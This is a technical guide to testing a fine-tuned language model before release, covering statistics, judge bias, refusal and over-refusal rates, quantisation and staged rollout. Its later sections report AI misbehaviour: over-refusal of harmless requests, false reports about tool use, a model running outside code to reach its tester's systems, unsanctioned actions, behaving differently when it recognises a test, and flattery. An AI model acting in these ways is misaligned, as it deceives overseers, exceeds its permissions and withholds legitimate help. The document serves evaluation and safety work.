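Suppose the margin is 2 points. The candidate passes if the observed difference minus 1.645 standard errors is above −2 points. A candidate that is exactly 2 points worse then has a 5% chance of passing, because 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard errors above its centre. For a candidate that is truly equal, the observed difference is above −0.842 standard errors 80% of the time. The test therefore has 80% power when the threshold falls at that point:

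$$-m+1.645\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}=-0.842\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n=p\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{m}\right)^2=0.20\left(\frac{2.487}{0.02}\right)^2\approx 3{,}100$$

With 500 prompts, a truly equal candidate would pass about 26% of the time. The number of prompts needed also depends heavily on the true difference. For the same power, the test needs about 1,400 prompts if the candidate is 1 point better and about 12,400 if it is 1 point worse. Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed.

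Singh uses the same formula for equivalence, which also requires showing that the candidate is no more than 2 points better. The formula gives too few prompts for this. The result must fall between both limits, so 3,100 prompts give only about 60% power, and 80% power would take about 4,300. A team deciding on a release can usually ignore the upper limit.

### Variation between answers and between training runs

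A model that samples its answers can pass a prompt once and fail it the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions. With one sampled answer per prompt, the 20% of changed prompts includes both kinds, but a single run can't show how much each contributes. If the team always takes the most probable token, the error bar leaves out the variation that users will see when the product samples.

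Running the incumbent twice measures the noise from sampling. Suppose 12% of prompts change between the two runs and the candidate's answers are equally variable. Then 12 of the 20 percentage points come from sampling and 8 from real differences between the models. Averaging four answers per prompt cuts the sampling part to a quarter:

$$0.08+\frac{0.12}{4}=0.11$$

The margin for 500 prompts falls from 3.9 to 2.9 points, and the noninferiority test needs about 1,700 prompts instead of 3,100. Averaging requires more answers in total, so it is useful when prompts are scarce and compute is plentiful. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, Wang estimates that combining pairing and averaging reduces the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

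Error bars calculated from prompts also don't measure how much the score would change if the team trained again. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 36-billion-weight Qwen model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting numbers and the order of the examples. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe that they had measured. The usual error bar for their 1,000 questions was ±3.4 points.

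In the worst run, the model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so the drop was probably partly a format problem. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, but with only three runs, its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7. The standard deviation also varies between tasks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports variances over five seeds that correspond to a standard deviation of about 4.3 points on one language-understanding task and 0.3 on another.

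Training noise matters less for a release than for research. Users will get one particular checkpoint, and the team can test that checkpoint directly, even if it came from the luckiest of three runs. But a claim that one dataset is better than another also applies to future runs, so it needs several seeds for each dataset. If the standard deviation between seeds is 1.5 points, three runs per dataset leave a standard error of 1.2 points in the difference between the two mean scores, from the seeds alone.

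### Judge models and human reviewers

A judge model can compare thousands of open-ended answers, but known biases may lead it to favor the longer answer, the answer in a particular position, or an answer in its own style. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But on pairs of deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. These figures are too old to apply to a 2026 judge, so a team has to measure its own judge's agreement with people and consistency across orders.

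Position bias is the easiest to remove. The team shows the judge each pair in both orders and counts a win only if the judge prefers the same answer both times. Otherwise, it counts a tie. To check for length bias, the team can compare the candidate's win rates when its answer is longer, shorter or about the same length. If the candidate wins 60% of pairs when its answer is longer and 45% when it is shorter, length probably accounts for much of its lead. People should then read some of the long answers, because the extra detail may be useful.

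A judge model's preference for its own style is a particular risk after SFT, because the candidate has learned to write like its teacher. If the judge is the teacher or a closely related model, it may score the candidate higher just for matching that style. A judge from another model family is safer, and two judges from different families are better still.

To calibrate the judge, people grade a random sample of answers from both models without knowing which model wrote them. Let $s$ be the share of good answers that the judge passes and $f$ the share of bad answers that it wrongly passes. If the true pass rate is $\pi$, the judge will report

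$$q=s\pi+f(1-\pi)\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

With $s=0.9$ and $f=0.2$, true pass rates of 70% and 75% appear as 69% and 72.5%, so the judge shrinks a 5-point improvement to 3.5. It is a worse problem if the judge's error rates differ between the two models. If the candidate's bad answers sound more confident and the judge passes 30% of them instead of 20%, an equally good candidate appears 3 points better. The team should therefore estimate $s$ and $f$ for each model separately.

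This correction is uncertain. With 200 human grades for one model, 60 of them for bad answers, the uncertainty in $s$ and $f$ alone gives the corrected pass rate a standard error of about 3.4 points. A sample of this size is enough to detect a seriously biased judge, but not to tell whether a 2-point difference in pass rate is real.

Direct human comparisons have a similar limit. With 200 pairs and no ties, the margin of error on the win rate is about 7 percentage points. People may also miss factual errors outside their field. Their time is best spent on cases where the judge's verdict depends on the order of the responses, where two judges disagree, or where the incumbent passes and the candidate fails. Reviewing these cases helps explain what has changed, but measuring how often each change occurs requires a random sample.

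Judges can also score answers wrongly because of a bug elsewhere in the software. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's test of Greek grammar, a bug left a stray marker at the start of some correct answers, and the judge failed them for it. Fixing the bug turned an apparent loss of grammatical ability into a gain.

### Settings that change the score

The same weights can produce very different scores under different test conditions:

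| What changed | Model and test | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| The rule for finding the final answer in the text | One unchanged model on GSM8K (Singh) | 23.2% and 56.6% |
| The model playing the customer | GLM-4.5-Air on retail service tasks (Chang and colleagues) | 57.0% and 80.7% |
| The organisation reporting the score | Qwen3.5-122B on AIME 2025 (Chang and colleagues) | 89.5%, 90.4% and 92.9% |

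In the GSM8K case, the model's output was identical, token for token. Averaging over many models doesn't remove such errors. All 12 of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's fine-tuned models seemed to have lost common-sense ability, by 3.0 points. On the same questions in a more constrained answer format, they showed a gain of 1.7 points.

Test software that omits the chat template can lower a score, as can the template mismatches described earlier. A system prompt that asks for short answers can lower a mathematics score by cutting the reasoning short. A limit on output tokens can do the same, and it affects some languages more than others because they need more tokens per word. Greek needs 2.3 to 2.5 times as many as English in the models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos tested.

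Sampling settings can change the average score as well as the noise. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions between one third and one. Sampling answers from these probabilities gives an average score of 67%. Always taking the more probable answer gives 75%, because the model is then right on every question where its probability of answering correctly is above one half. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

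The team should test the candidate with the product's template, system prompt and sampling settings, and store these in one versioned file with the token limit, the answer-extraction code, and the judge's version and prompt. It should rerun the incumbent under the same settings instead of reusing an old score. It should also compare the incumbent with itself, to check that the set-up reports no difference where none exists, and with a deliberately damaged copy, to check that the set-up can detect a real one.

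## Testing refusals and harmful behaviour

A base model has not been trained to refuse requests. If a user asks how to blow up a house, it may well continue with instructions, so the SFT data has to teach it what to refuse. If a team starts from a finished assistant instead, the model already refuses some requests, and further training can damage that behaviour.

### Safety loss in a finished assistant

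In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to disrupt the safety training of two leading models of the time, and that harmless data could also weaken refusals. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) summarises the work.

Newer chat models can also become less likely to refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights on five ordinary datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After 200 training steps on Alpaca data, it began to plan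 the robbery, but after the same training on school mathematics it still refused.

General instruction data weakened refusals most. Alpaca weakened them in all 21 LoRA runs on the seven dense models, with a median rise of 22 points in harmful answers. The mathematics and medical datasets did so in only three of 42 runs, all with OLMo 2 13B. This is probably because every Alpaca answer begins by doing what the user asked, while mathematics data mainly teaches the model how to handle mathematics problems. Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did. On the instruction datasets, Llama answered 34% to 59% of harmful requests after LoRA and 54% to 84% after full fine-tuning. Runs that differed only in their random seed were up to 26 points apart, so one good run doesn't show that a dataset is safe.

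Cao and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal activity to separate harmful from harmless requests. At the end of the user's request, the classifier still worked almost perfectly in every fine-tuned version. The separation shrank only at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins. The fine-tuned models evidently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones but were less likely to refuse the harmful ones.

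The language of the fine-tuning data also affects refusals. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* reports tests of fine-tuning on harmless data in nine languages. In some settings, compliance with adversarial requests rose fourfold, and the increase did not show up in general capability scores. A team should therefore test refusals in every language its product supports.

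One remedy is to change the training objective. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes a method that reinforces the original model's refusals during fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) warns that nobody can judge such methods without knowing how much the safety score varies for other reasons. The 26-point range between seeds supports this warning. The more common remedy is to add safety examples to the data.

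### Measuring two rates

A refusal test needs a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. The unsafe-answer rate is the share of harmful requests the model helps with, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests it refuses. The harmless requests should resemble harmful ones, such as "How do I blow up a balloon?", because few models refuse obviously harmless requests. XSTest, a common benchmark, has 250 harmless prompts of this kind.

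Searching answers for phrases such as "I can't help" is an unreliable way to count refusals. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), which used 420 harmful and 350 harmless prompts, reports that keyword matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models because fine-tuning changes how they word refusals. A judge model is better, but it needs a rule for partial answers. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) counts an answer as unsafe if it gives harmful information after a warning, and counts an answer to a harmless question as a refusal if it contains any warning. The second rule is strict, so over-refusal rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

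Suppose a team adds refusals to its training data and tests the model before and after on 500 prompts of each kind. These figures are invented:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to 500 harmful requests | 100 (20%) | 10 (2%) |
| Needless refusals of 500 harmless requests | 20 (4%) | 110 (22%) |
| Correct responses to all 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 880 (88%) |

The combined score is the same, although the two models behave very differently. The score also depends on the mix of prompts in the test. With 800 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones, it would rise from 83% to 94%. Real traffic has the opposite balance. If 10,000 requests include 50 harmful ones and 500 harmless ones that look suspicious, the change prevents nine unsafe answers and causes 90 needless refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the unsafe answers are, which an average doesn't measure.

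A team should set separate limits for the unsafe-answer rate and the over-refusal rate, because training that lowers one can raise the other. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. Its unsafe-answer rate on three general benchmarks fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but its over-refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. A combined measure can hide a high unsafe-answer rate. Kim and Kim report one, the F1 score, alongside the separate rates. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.67 despite answering at least 69% of the harmful requests, while a model that answered 2% of them but refused many harmless ones scored 0.56.

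### How many refusals, and what kind

Kim and Kim give the most useful evidence for a team starting from a base model. They fine-tuned four raw base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 refusals, then tried up to 2,048 refusals. They also changed the wording, so that some refusals had only a stock apology, some had an apology and a reason, and some had only the reason. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, with unsafe answers measured on AdvBench and over-refusal on XSTest, were:

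| Wording of the refusals | Unsafe, 256 examples | Over-refusal, 256 | Unsafe, 2,048 examples | Over-refusal, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock apology only | 3% | 52% | 1% | 84% |
| Stock apology and reason | 2% | 61% | 0% | 65% |
| Reason only | 2% | 29% | 2% | 30% |

Training on 256 examples was enough to make the model refuse blunt requests, and adding more stock apologies mainly made it refuse harmless questions. Disguised and more varied requests are harder to train a model to refuse. With 256 examples, the reason-only model still complied with 17% of WildJailbreak prompts and 25% of HarmBench prompts.

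The fixed opening seems to encourage the model to react to single words. In one experiment, Kim and Kim added the apology only to refusals of requests containing a particular word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, down from 88%. Even a friendly fixed opening, "Thank you for asking!", raised over-refusal. Using fifteen different apologies, each followed by a reason, lowered it from 61% to 45%. Reasons that named the requested action worked best, with 20% over-refusal and 4% unsafe answers. On the same tests, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 15% over-refusal and 7% unsafe answers.

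If the model gives a reason without explicitly refusing, the user can be left unsure whether it will help, so a product may still need a short "no". The results suggest varying the wording of this refusal and putting it later in the response.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that a model often responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts when refusals make up about 5% of its data. That would be 3,000 of the 60,000 illustrative pairs. But *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) points out that the earlier work's data contained no examples to prevent over-refusal, so the figure doesn't cover the over-refusal rate.

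*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that over-refusal nearly doubled in a small Brazilian-Portuguese model after its developers increased the harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465. They kept the same number of general examples, whose share of the data fell from about 49% to 10.6%. Restoring that share fixed most of the problem, but the model still refused some requests about helping a friend in crisis until the developers added more examples of those. They compared versions on only 34 harmless prompts, so the size of each change is uncertain.

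Harmless training examples reduce over-refusal more efficiently when they resemble the prompts a model should refuse. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), training on Alpaca data alongside refusals left strong over-refusal, while harmless examples built around the phrases that trigger refusals gave a much better balance. López-Ávila and colleagues generated pairs of prompts on the same topic, one harmful and one harmless. Adding the harmless prompts to the training data reduced over-refusal on new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, but refusals of the harmful prompts in those pairs also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. In a separate comparison, replacing another model's answers to harmless prompts with the trained model's own checked answers reduced over-refusal on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2%, with a modest rise in unsafe answers.

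Generating this data by sampling can lose the hardest prompts, as it does in mathematics. López-Ávila and colleagues asked the model once for a refusal of each harmful prompt, and 19.9% of the prompts had no refusal that passed the check. Repeated attempts with stronger instructions reduced the loss to 0.2%. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the reverse case, where a model must answer harmless prompts that look like attacks. The model refused 17.5% of the time, and 9% of the prompts were lost because it refused them in all four attempts. If every prompt were equally likely to be refused, only 0.1% would be lost this way, so the lost prompts must mostly be ones the model nearly always refuses.

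For the 60,000 pairs, a reasonable first attempt is 1,500 refusals with specific, varied reasons and 1,500 harmless counterparts. The team can then adjust either number according to the two rates.

### Behaviour beyond refusals

A narrow fine-tune needs broad tests because its side effects can appear in areas unrelated to the training data. For example, training OLMo 2 13B on school mathematics raised the share of harmful requests it answered by 23 to 35 percentage points, which mathematics tests alone would miss. Emergent misalignment is a more extreme case. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found that training a small assistant on single tasks also disturbed internal features with no apparent connection to those tasks. That doesn't prove the model's behaviour changed, but it is a reason to test behaviour unrelated to the training tasks.

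Some behaviours are common enough to test every time:

| Behaviour | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery, which led OpenAI to withdraw a model update in 2025 | Ask a question alone, then again after the user states a wrong opinion | The answer changes to match the opinion |
| False claims about its own actions | Give the model a broken tool and compare its report with the log | It reports a result it never obtained |
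| Misuse of tools | Leave a forbidden file or account within reach | It uses the file or account to finish the task |
| Poor conduct in long conversations | Repeat a complaint or a refused request over 20 turns | It gives in, turns hostile or drops its instructions |

Impossible tasks are particularly useful for exposing harmful behaviour. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, once misconfigured a cybersecurity test, making it impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to reach the institute's own systems. A team should run such tests repeatedly and without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another UK AISI evaluation, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, so a single run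 would have had a 79% chance of showing no such actions.

A fixed list of tests can't reveal traits that nobody thought to include. In open-ended probing, one model plays the user and invents situations, and another reads the transcripts and describes anything unusual. Petri, an open-source framework from Anthropic, supports this. It also helps a small team to give a judge a few hundred pairs of answers from the candidate and the incumbent and ask how they differ, without naming a behaviour. People should then check the reported differences, because a judge asked to find something odd will usually report something, whether or not the difference is real.

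### When the model recognises the test

All these tests assume that the model behaves the same way in use as it does in testing. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is in a test (as defined in O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*), weakens that assumption. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening in the newest models. According to a Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

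Suppose a model shows no bad behaviour in 300 runs. If it behaves as it would in real use, the team can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 1%. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it classifies a run as a likely test. If it classifies 96% of the runs that way, only the other 12 count as evidence, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 22%.

The worst case is probably too pessimistic, because a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic found awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. Excluding the same share of the 300 runs would leave 171 and make the limit 1.7%. Anthropic gave little indication of how awareness changed the behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*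 (2025), however, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported that removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it.

A failed test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

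Test awareness also complicates comparisons between models. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the same scenario, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the difference. A team comparing a candidate with the model it would replace should count how often each one mentions a test, and compare their failure rates in the runs where neither does.

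A model's failure to mention that it is being tested proves little about whether it has noticed. UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the figure was at most six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also recognise a test without saying so. Training a model not to mention tests would be a mistake, since it might only hide the awareness.

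More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise. UK AISI simulated a coding agent's work inside an AI company, and models in the simulation considered whether they were being tested much less often than with Petri alone. A small team can make its tests more realistic by reusing real conversations, with permission and without personal data, and by keeping the product's own tools. An 8-billion-weight model probably recognises tests less often than these frontier models, and the team can check this by mixing test transcripts with real ones and asking the candidate model which are which.

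### When a test fails

The team should first read the failed answers, because the model doesn't need to change if the judge was wrong. If the fault is real and comes from the training data, the team should repair the data. To reduce over-refusal, it should add more harmless counterparts to harmful prompts and cut some of the stock apologies. If the model gives unsafe answers on one topic, the team should add refusals on that topic. If the model makes false claims about tool use, the team can look for demonstrations in which the assistant reports an action that isn't in the log.

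Retraining from the original starting model on the whole repaired mixture is usually safer than briefly training the candidate on more refusals, since training on refusals alone produced the 74% over-refusal rate in Qwen3-8B. Stopping earlier only partly helps a team that began with a finished assistant. In Cao and colleagues' runs that weakened refusals, nine of the final 22 points of harm appeared in the first 25 of 200 steps. LoRA or a base model with its own refusal data may work better. Any retrained model needs to repeat all the tests, with new prompts for the behaviour that failed.

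Restricting how the model is used makes sense when the failure depends on something the team controls. If the model misuses a payment tool, the team can remove the tool or require a person to approve each payment. If the model behaves worse after 30 turns, the product can start a new conversation at 20. A separate filter can block some harmful requests, but it also adds needless refusals, so the team has to measure the rates of harmful responses and needless refusals again with the filter in place.

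## Deciding on release and rolling out in stages

A new filter or system prompt can change a product's answers as much as new weights can. The team should therefore bundle everything that shapes an answer, and approve, release and withdraw the bundle as a whole. Each part needs a version number and a hash that identifies its exact contents.

| Part of the bundle | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights or adapter | A hash of every weight file and, for an adapter, of the exact base model it belongs to |
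| Tokeniser and chat template | Hashes of both files, including any default system message |
| System prompt | The exact text |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, token limit and stop tokens |
| Numerical precision | The number format, and the tool and version that converted the weights |
| Serving code | The engine version, attention kernel, batch limits and type of GPU |

Olmo 3.1 is a good example of versioned weights. According to the *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT*, the Allen Institute for AI published intermediate SFT checkpoints under names such as "step_1375". A user can load one by adding its name to the loading command, which otherwise loads the main version, the final checkpoint. These names are branches, and their owner can later point them at different files, so a team that needs exactly the same weights next year should also record a hash.

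### Testing the bundle instead of the weights

Identical weights can give different answers in different software. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, ran a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 500 questions in nine set-ups and compared the most probable first token of each answer:

| What changed | Questions with a different first token |
|---|---|
| 32-bit to 16-bit (BF16) arithmetic | 1.8% |
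| Batches of 1 to batches of 50 | 1.0% |
| BF16 weights to 8-bit weights | 3.6% |
| One attention program to another, in BF16 | 8.0% |

In the five set-ups with 16-bit numbers and the standard attention program, every change occurred on one of 39 questions where the two leading tokens were almost tied. A different token isn't necessarily worse, but such a tie can be between refusing and complying, and an average score over all prompts would hardly show that change.

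Quantising a model's weights to 4 bits makes it about four times smaller, but can affect refusals much more than quality. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine versions, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while the quality score improved or stayed within two points of the original. A team that repeated only its quality tests would have missed the drop and released all nine. Seven of the nine came from AWQ and GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods.

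Quantization can also increase refusals. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026), a 3-billion-weight Llama model complied with 45.0% of jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request, while its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. A different 4-bit format had no clear effect on the same model, so the number of bits doesn't predict the result.

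Kaya also tested 8-bit copies as a control, which changed the judge model's verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts without clearly changing the overall rate. The team should therefore compare overall rates rather than individual verdicts, which change even when quantisation does no harm. Both studies used small models, and larger ones may be less sensitive, but rerunning the refusal tests takes little effort.

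Merging a LoRA adapter into the weights can undo the training. Some developers now publish models directly in 4-bit formats, which store each weight as a signed value (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6) multiplied by a scale shared with neighbouring weights. If the adapter changes a stored 2 to 2.1, rounding returns it to 2. In *Scale-QLoRA*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) merged an adapter into such a model in the obvious way, and its accuracy at classifying bank customers' questions fell from 93.0% to 55.6%.

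Keeping the adapter separate avoids this, but in one measurement it made generation 24% slower. Li and colleagues applied the 4-bit rounding during training, so the model had already adapted to it, and lost at most 0.2 points. Whichever method it chooses, the team should compare the model before and after merging on a few hundred prompts, then run the full tests on the finished bundle.

### A release gate for the illustration

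A release gate is the set of conditions that a candidate must meet. For the 8-billion-weight model trained on 60,000 pairs, it could look like this, with invented limits:

| Condition | Limit | Who may grant an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Required improvement | Judges prefer the candidate to the incumbent significantly more than half the time on 1,000 new prompts | Product lead |
| Loss elsewhere | 95% confidence that the average drop is under 2 points, on 6,400 prompts in mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following | Product lead, with a written reason |
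| Unsafe answers | At most 10 in 500 harmful requests, and none in the most dangerous categories | Nobody |
| Needless refusals | At most 25 in 500 harmless requests | Product lead and safety lead together |
| General conduct | Two people who did not train the model read 200 answers and find no serious fault | Safety lead |
| Cost | At most 10% more tokens per answer | Operations lead |
| Speed | 95% of answers finish within 8 seconds at peak load | Operations lead |

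The safety limits are absolute because limits relative to the current model can let small losses add up. If each release may be 2 points worse than the last, five releases can lose 10 points in total even though each one passes. Ordinary abilities can decline in the same way, so the team should occasionally compare the candidate with a much older version too.

The conduct review needs the authority to block a release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company approved a flattering GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew. Benchmark results were good and users in a small trial liked the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for flattery and relied on the benchmark and trial results. It has since promised to approve behaviour explicitly for each launch, and to block a launch based on testers'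 impressions even when the user trial goes well.

The team should set all the limits before it sees any results. After weeks of work on a candidate, the team can easily find reasons to accept a possible drop of 2.3 points when the limit was 2. Moving the limit also means the stated error rates no longer hold, since a test designed to pass a bad candidate 5% of the time will pass it more often if near misses count. If a limit proves unreasonable, the team can change it for the next candidate.

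Fixing the rules in advance also makes it harder for researchers to overstate how well their own methods work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) registered three hypotheses about their forecasts of how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave. One was that the forecasts would be more accurate than assuming the previous model's rates, and the data didn't support it. The forecasts did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by at least half. Without the registered hypothesis, the researchers could easily have presented that as their main result.

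### Twenty checks

Suppose the team also runs 20 narrower checks, each of which raises an alarm if the candidate scores significantly below the incumbent. If the checks are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, an unchanged model fails at least one with probability $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%, up from 46% for the 12 benchmarks. Real checks overlap, so the figure is usually somewhat lower, but a rule that blocks the release after any alarm would still reject many good candidates. The table compares this rule with three alternatives. The third column assumes that one ability has really dropped, by enough for a single ordinary check to detect it 80% of the time.

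| Rule | Unchanged model fails | Check misses the real drop | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm blocks | 64% | 20% | People start to ignore alarms |
| Retest failed checks once on new prompts, and block after a second failure | 5% | 36% | The team keeps retesting until the candidate passes |
| Lower each check's false-alarm rate to 0.25% | 5% | 63% | Real faults reach users |
| Let only the four most important checks block | 19% | 20% for those four | A serious fault appears in a check that can't block |

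Retesting is better than the stricter threshold here because it collects more evidence where there is doubt. Kaya used the Holm correction, a slightly milder form of the stricter threshold. With 20 checks, the most significant result has to pass at 5%/20, the next at 5%/19, and so on until one fails. This makes sense for a research claim, where a false alarm is the main worry, but missing a real fault is often worse when deciding on a release.

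Ranking checks also carries a risk, as OpenAI's experience shows. Before the GPT-4o update, the company used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress, not to block launches. A reasonable compromise is to let a few checks block release, allow each of them one retest, and require someone to investigate alarms from all other checks before then. For safety limits, the team should combine the retest results with the first results instead of replacing them, because an unsafe answer in the first test still counts even if the next 500 prompts produce none.

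The condition on loss elsewhere works differently, because the test results have to show that the candidate is not meaningfully worse. If an equally good candidate has an 80% chance of passing each such test, it has only a 1% chance of passing 20 independent ones, so the gate pools the abilities into one large test. If a fifth of the prompts change result, as in the earlier example, an equally good candidate passes the pooled test about 97% of the time. The 20 narrower checks are still useful for finding a large drop in one ability that the average hides.

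### Replaying recorded conversations

A candidate that passes the gate has so far answered only prompts that the team chose. The next steps bring it closer to real use, starting where a failure can't reach anyone. These conditions are again invented:

| Stage | Start when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Replay 20,000 recorded conversations | The bundle has passed the gate | A person confirms a severe unsafe answer, or a known fault is twice as common as in the incumbent's replay |
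| Run unseen beside the incumbent for 7 days | The replay is clean and no tool call can reach a real system | Over 0.5% of requests fail, or answers miss the speed limit at peak load |
| Serve 2% of users for at least 7 days | Alarms work in a rehearsal and the incumbent is still running | A person confirms one severe failure, or complaints are significantly more common than with the incumbent |
| Serve 25%, then all users | At least 3,000 conversations have passed without a severe failure, and the safety lead agrees | Any earlier stop condition applies, or repeated tests on the live system fall below the gate's limits |

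Moving to the next stage should require approval, but any engineer on duty should be able to stop a stage without asking. The response to an alarm should depend on the problem, and Wu and Xu suggest three levels: log the problem, pause the rollout or reroute the affected requests, and return to the reference version.

OpenAI now replays past conversations with a new model before releasing it. In the method Williams and colleagues tested, software takes a recorded conversation up to a user's message and has the candidate model write a new reply in place of the old model's. Judge models then check the new replies for known and new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from users who had allowed this, after removing identifying details. They kept the grading instructions fixed so that they could repeat the same measurement after release.

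According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. Replay also makes tests harder for models to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real traffic, but it recognised traditional tests almost every time.

The worst forecast shows why the whole bundle matters. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay set-up and the real product, probably in the software used to generate answers. A team can reduce such errors by also replaying the incumbent through the same set-up and comparing the two replays,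 since a fault in the set-up should affect both.

Replay has other limits. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it covers only one new answer per conversation. Letting an unreleased agent repeat real actions, such as changing files, is also dangerous, so the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, the code and past tool results, a judge could no longer tell replayed sessions from real ones.

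A team without its own traffic can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models. In OpenAI's tests, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private data.

### Running unseen, then serving a few users

In a shadow test, the candidate receives copies of live requests, but users see only the incumbent's answers. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, offers shadow tests as a standard feature. Its *Shadow tests* page recommends them for catching configuration errors and measuring speed and error rates. A test lasts seven days by default and 30 at most, according to AWS's *Create a shadow test*. A full week is useful because traffic varies between weekdays and weekends. A shadow test can't show how users react to the candidate, because their follow-up messages respond to the incumbent's answers.

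A staged rollout starts with a limited release, often called a canary. AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* describes sending a small share of traffic to the new version, watching it for a set period and then moving the rest, either at once or in equal steps. If an alarm goes off, all traffic returns to the old version. AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring* warns that this automatic return works only if the team has already set up alarms. Alarms for speed and failed requests are not enough, because a model can give harmful advice quickly and without technical errors. The team has to add its own measures, such as the share of answers that reach the length limit or that a judge model marks as unsafe.

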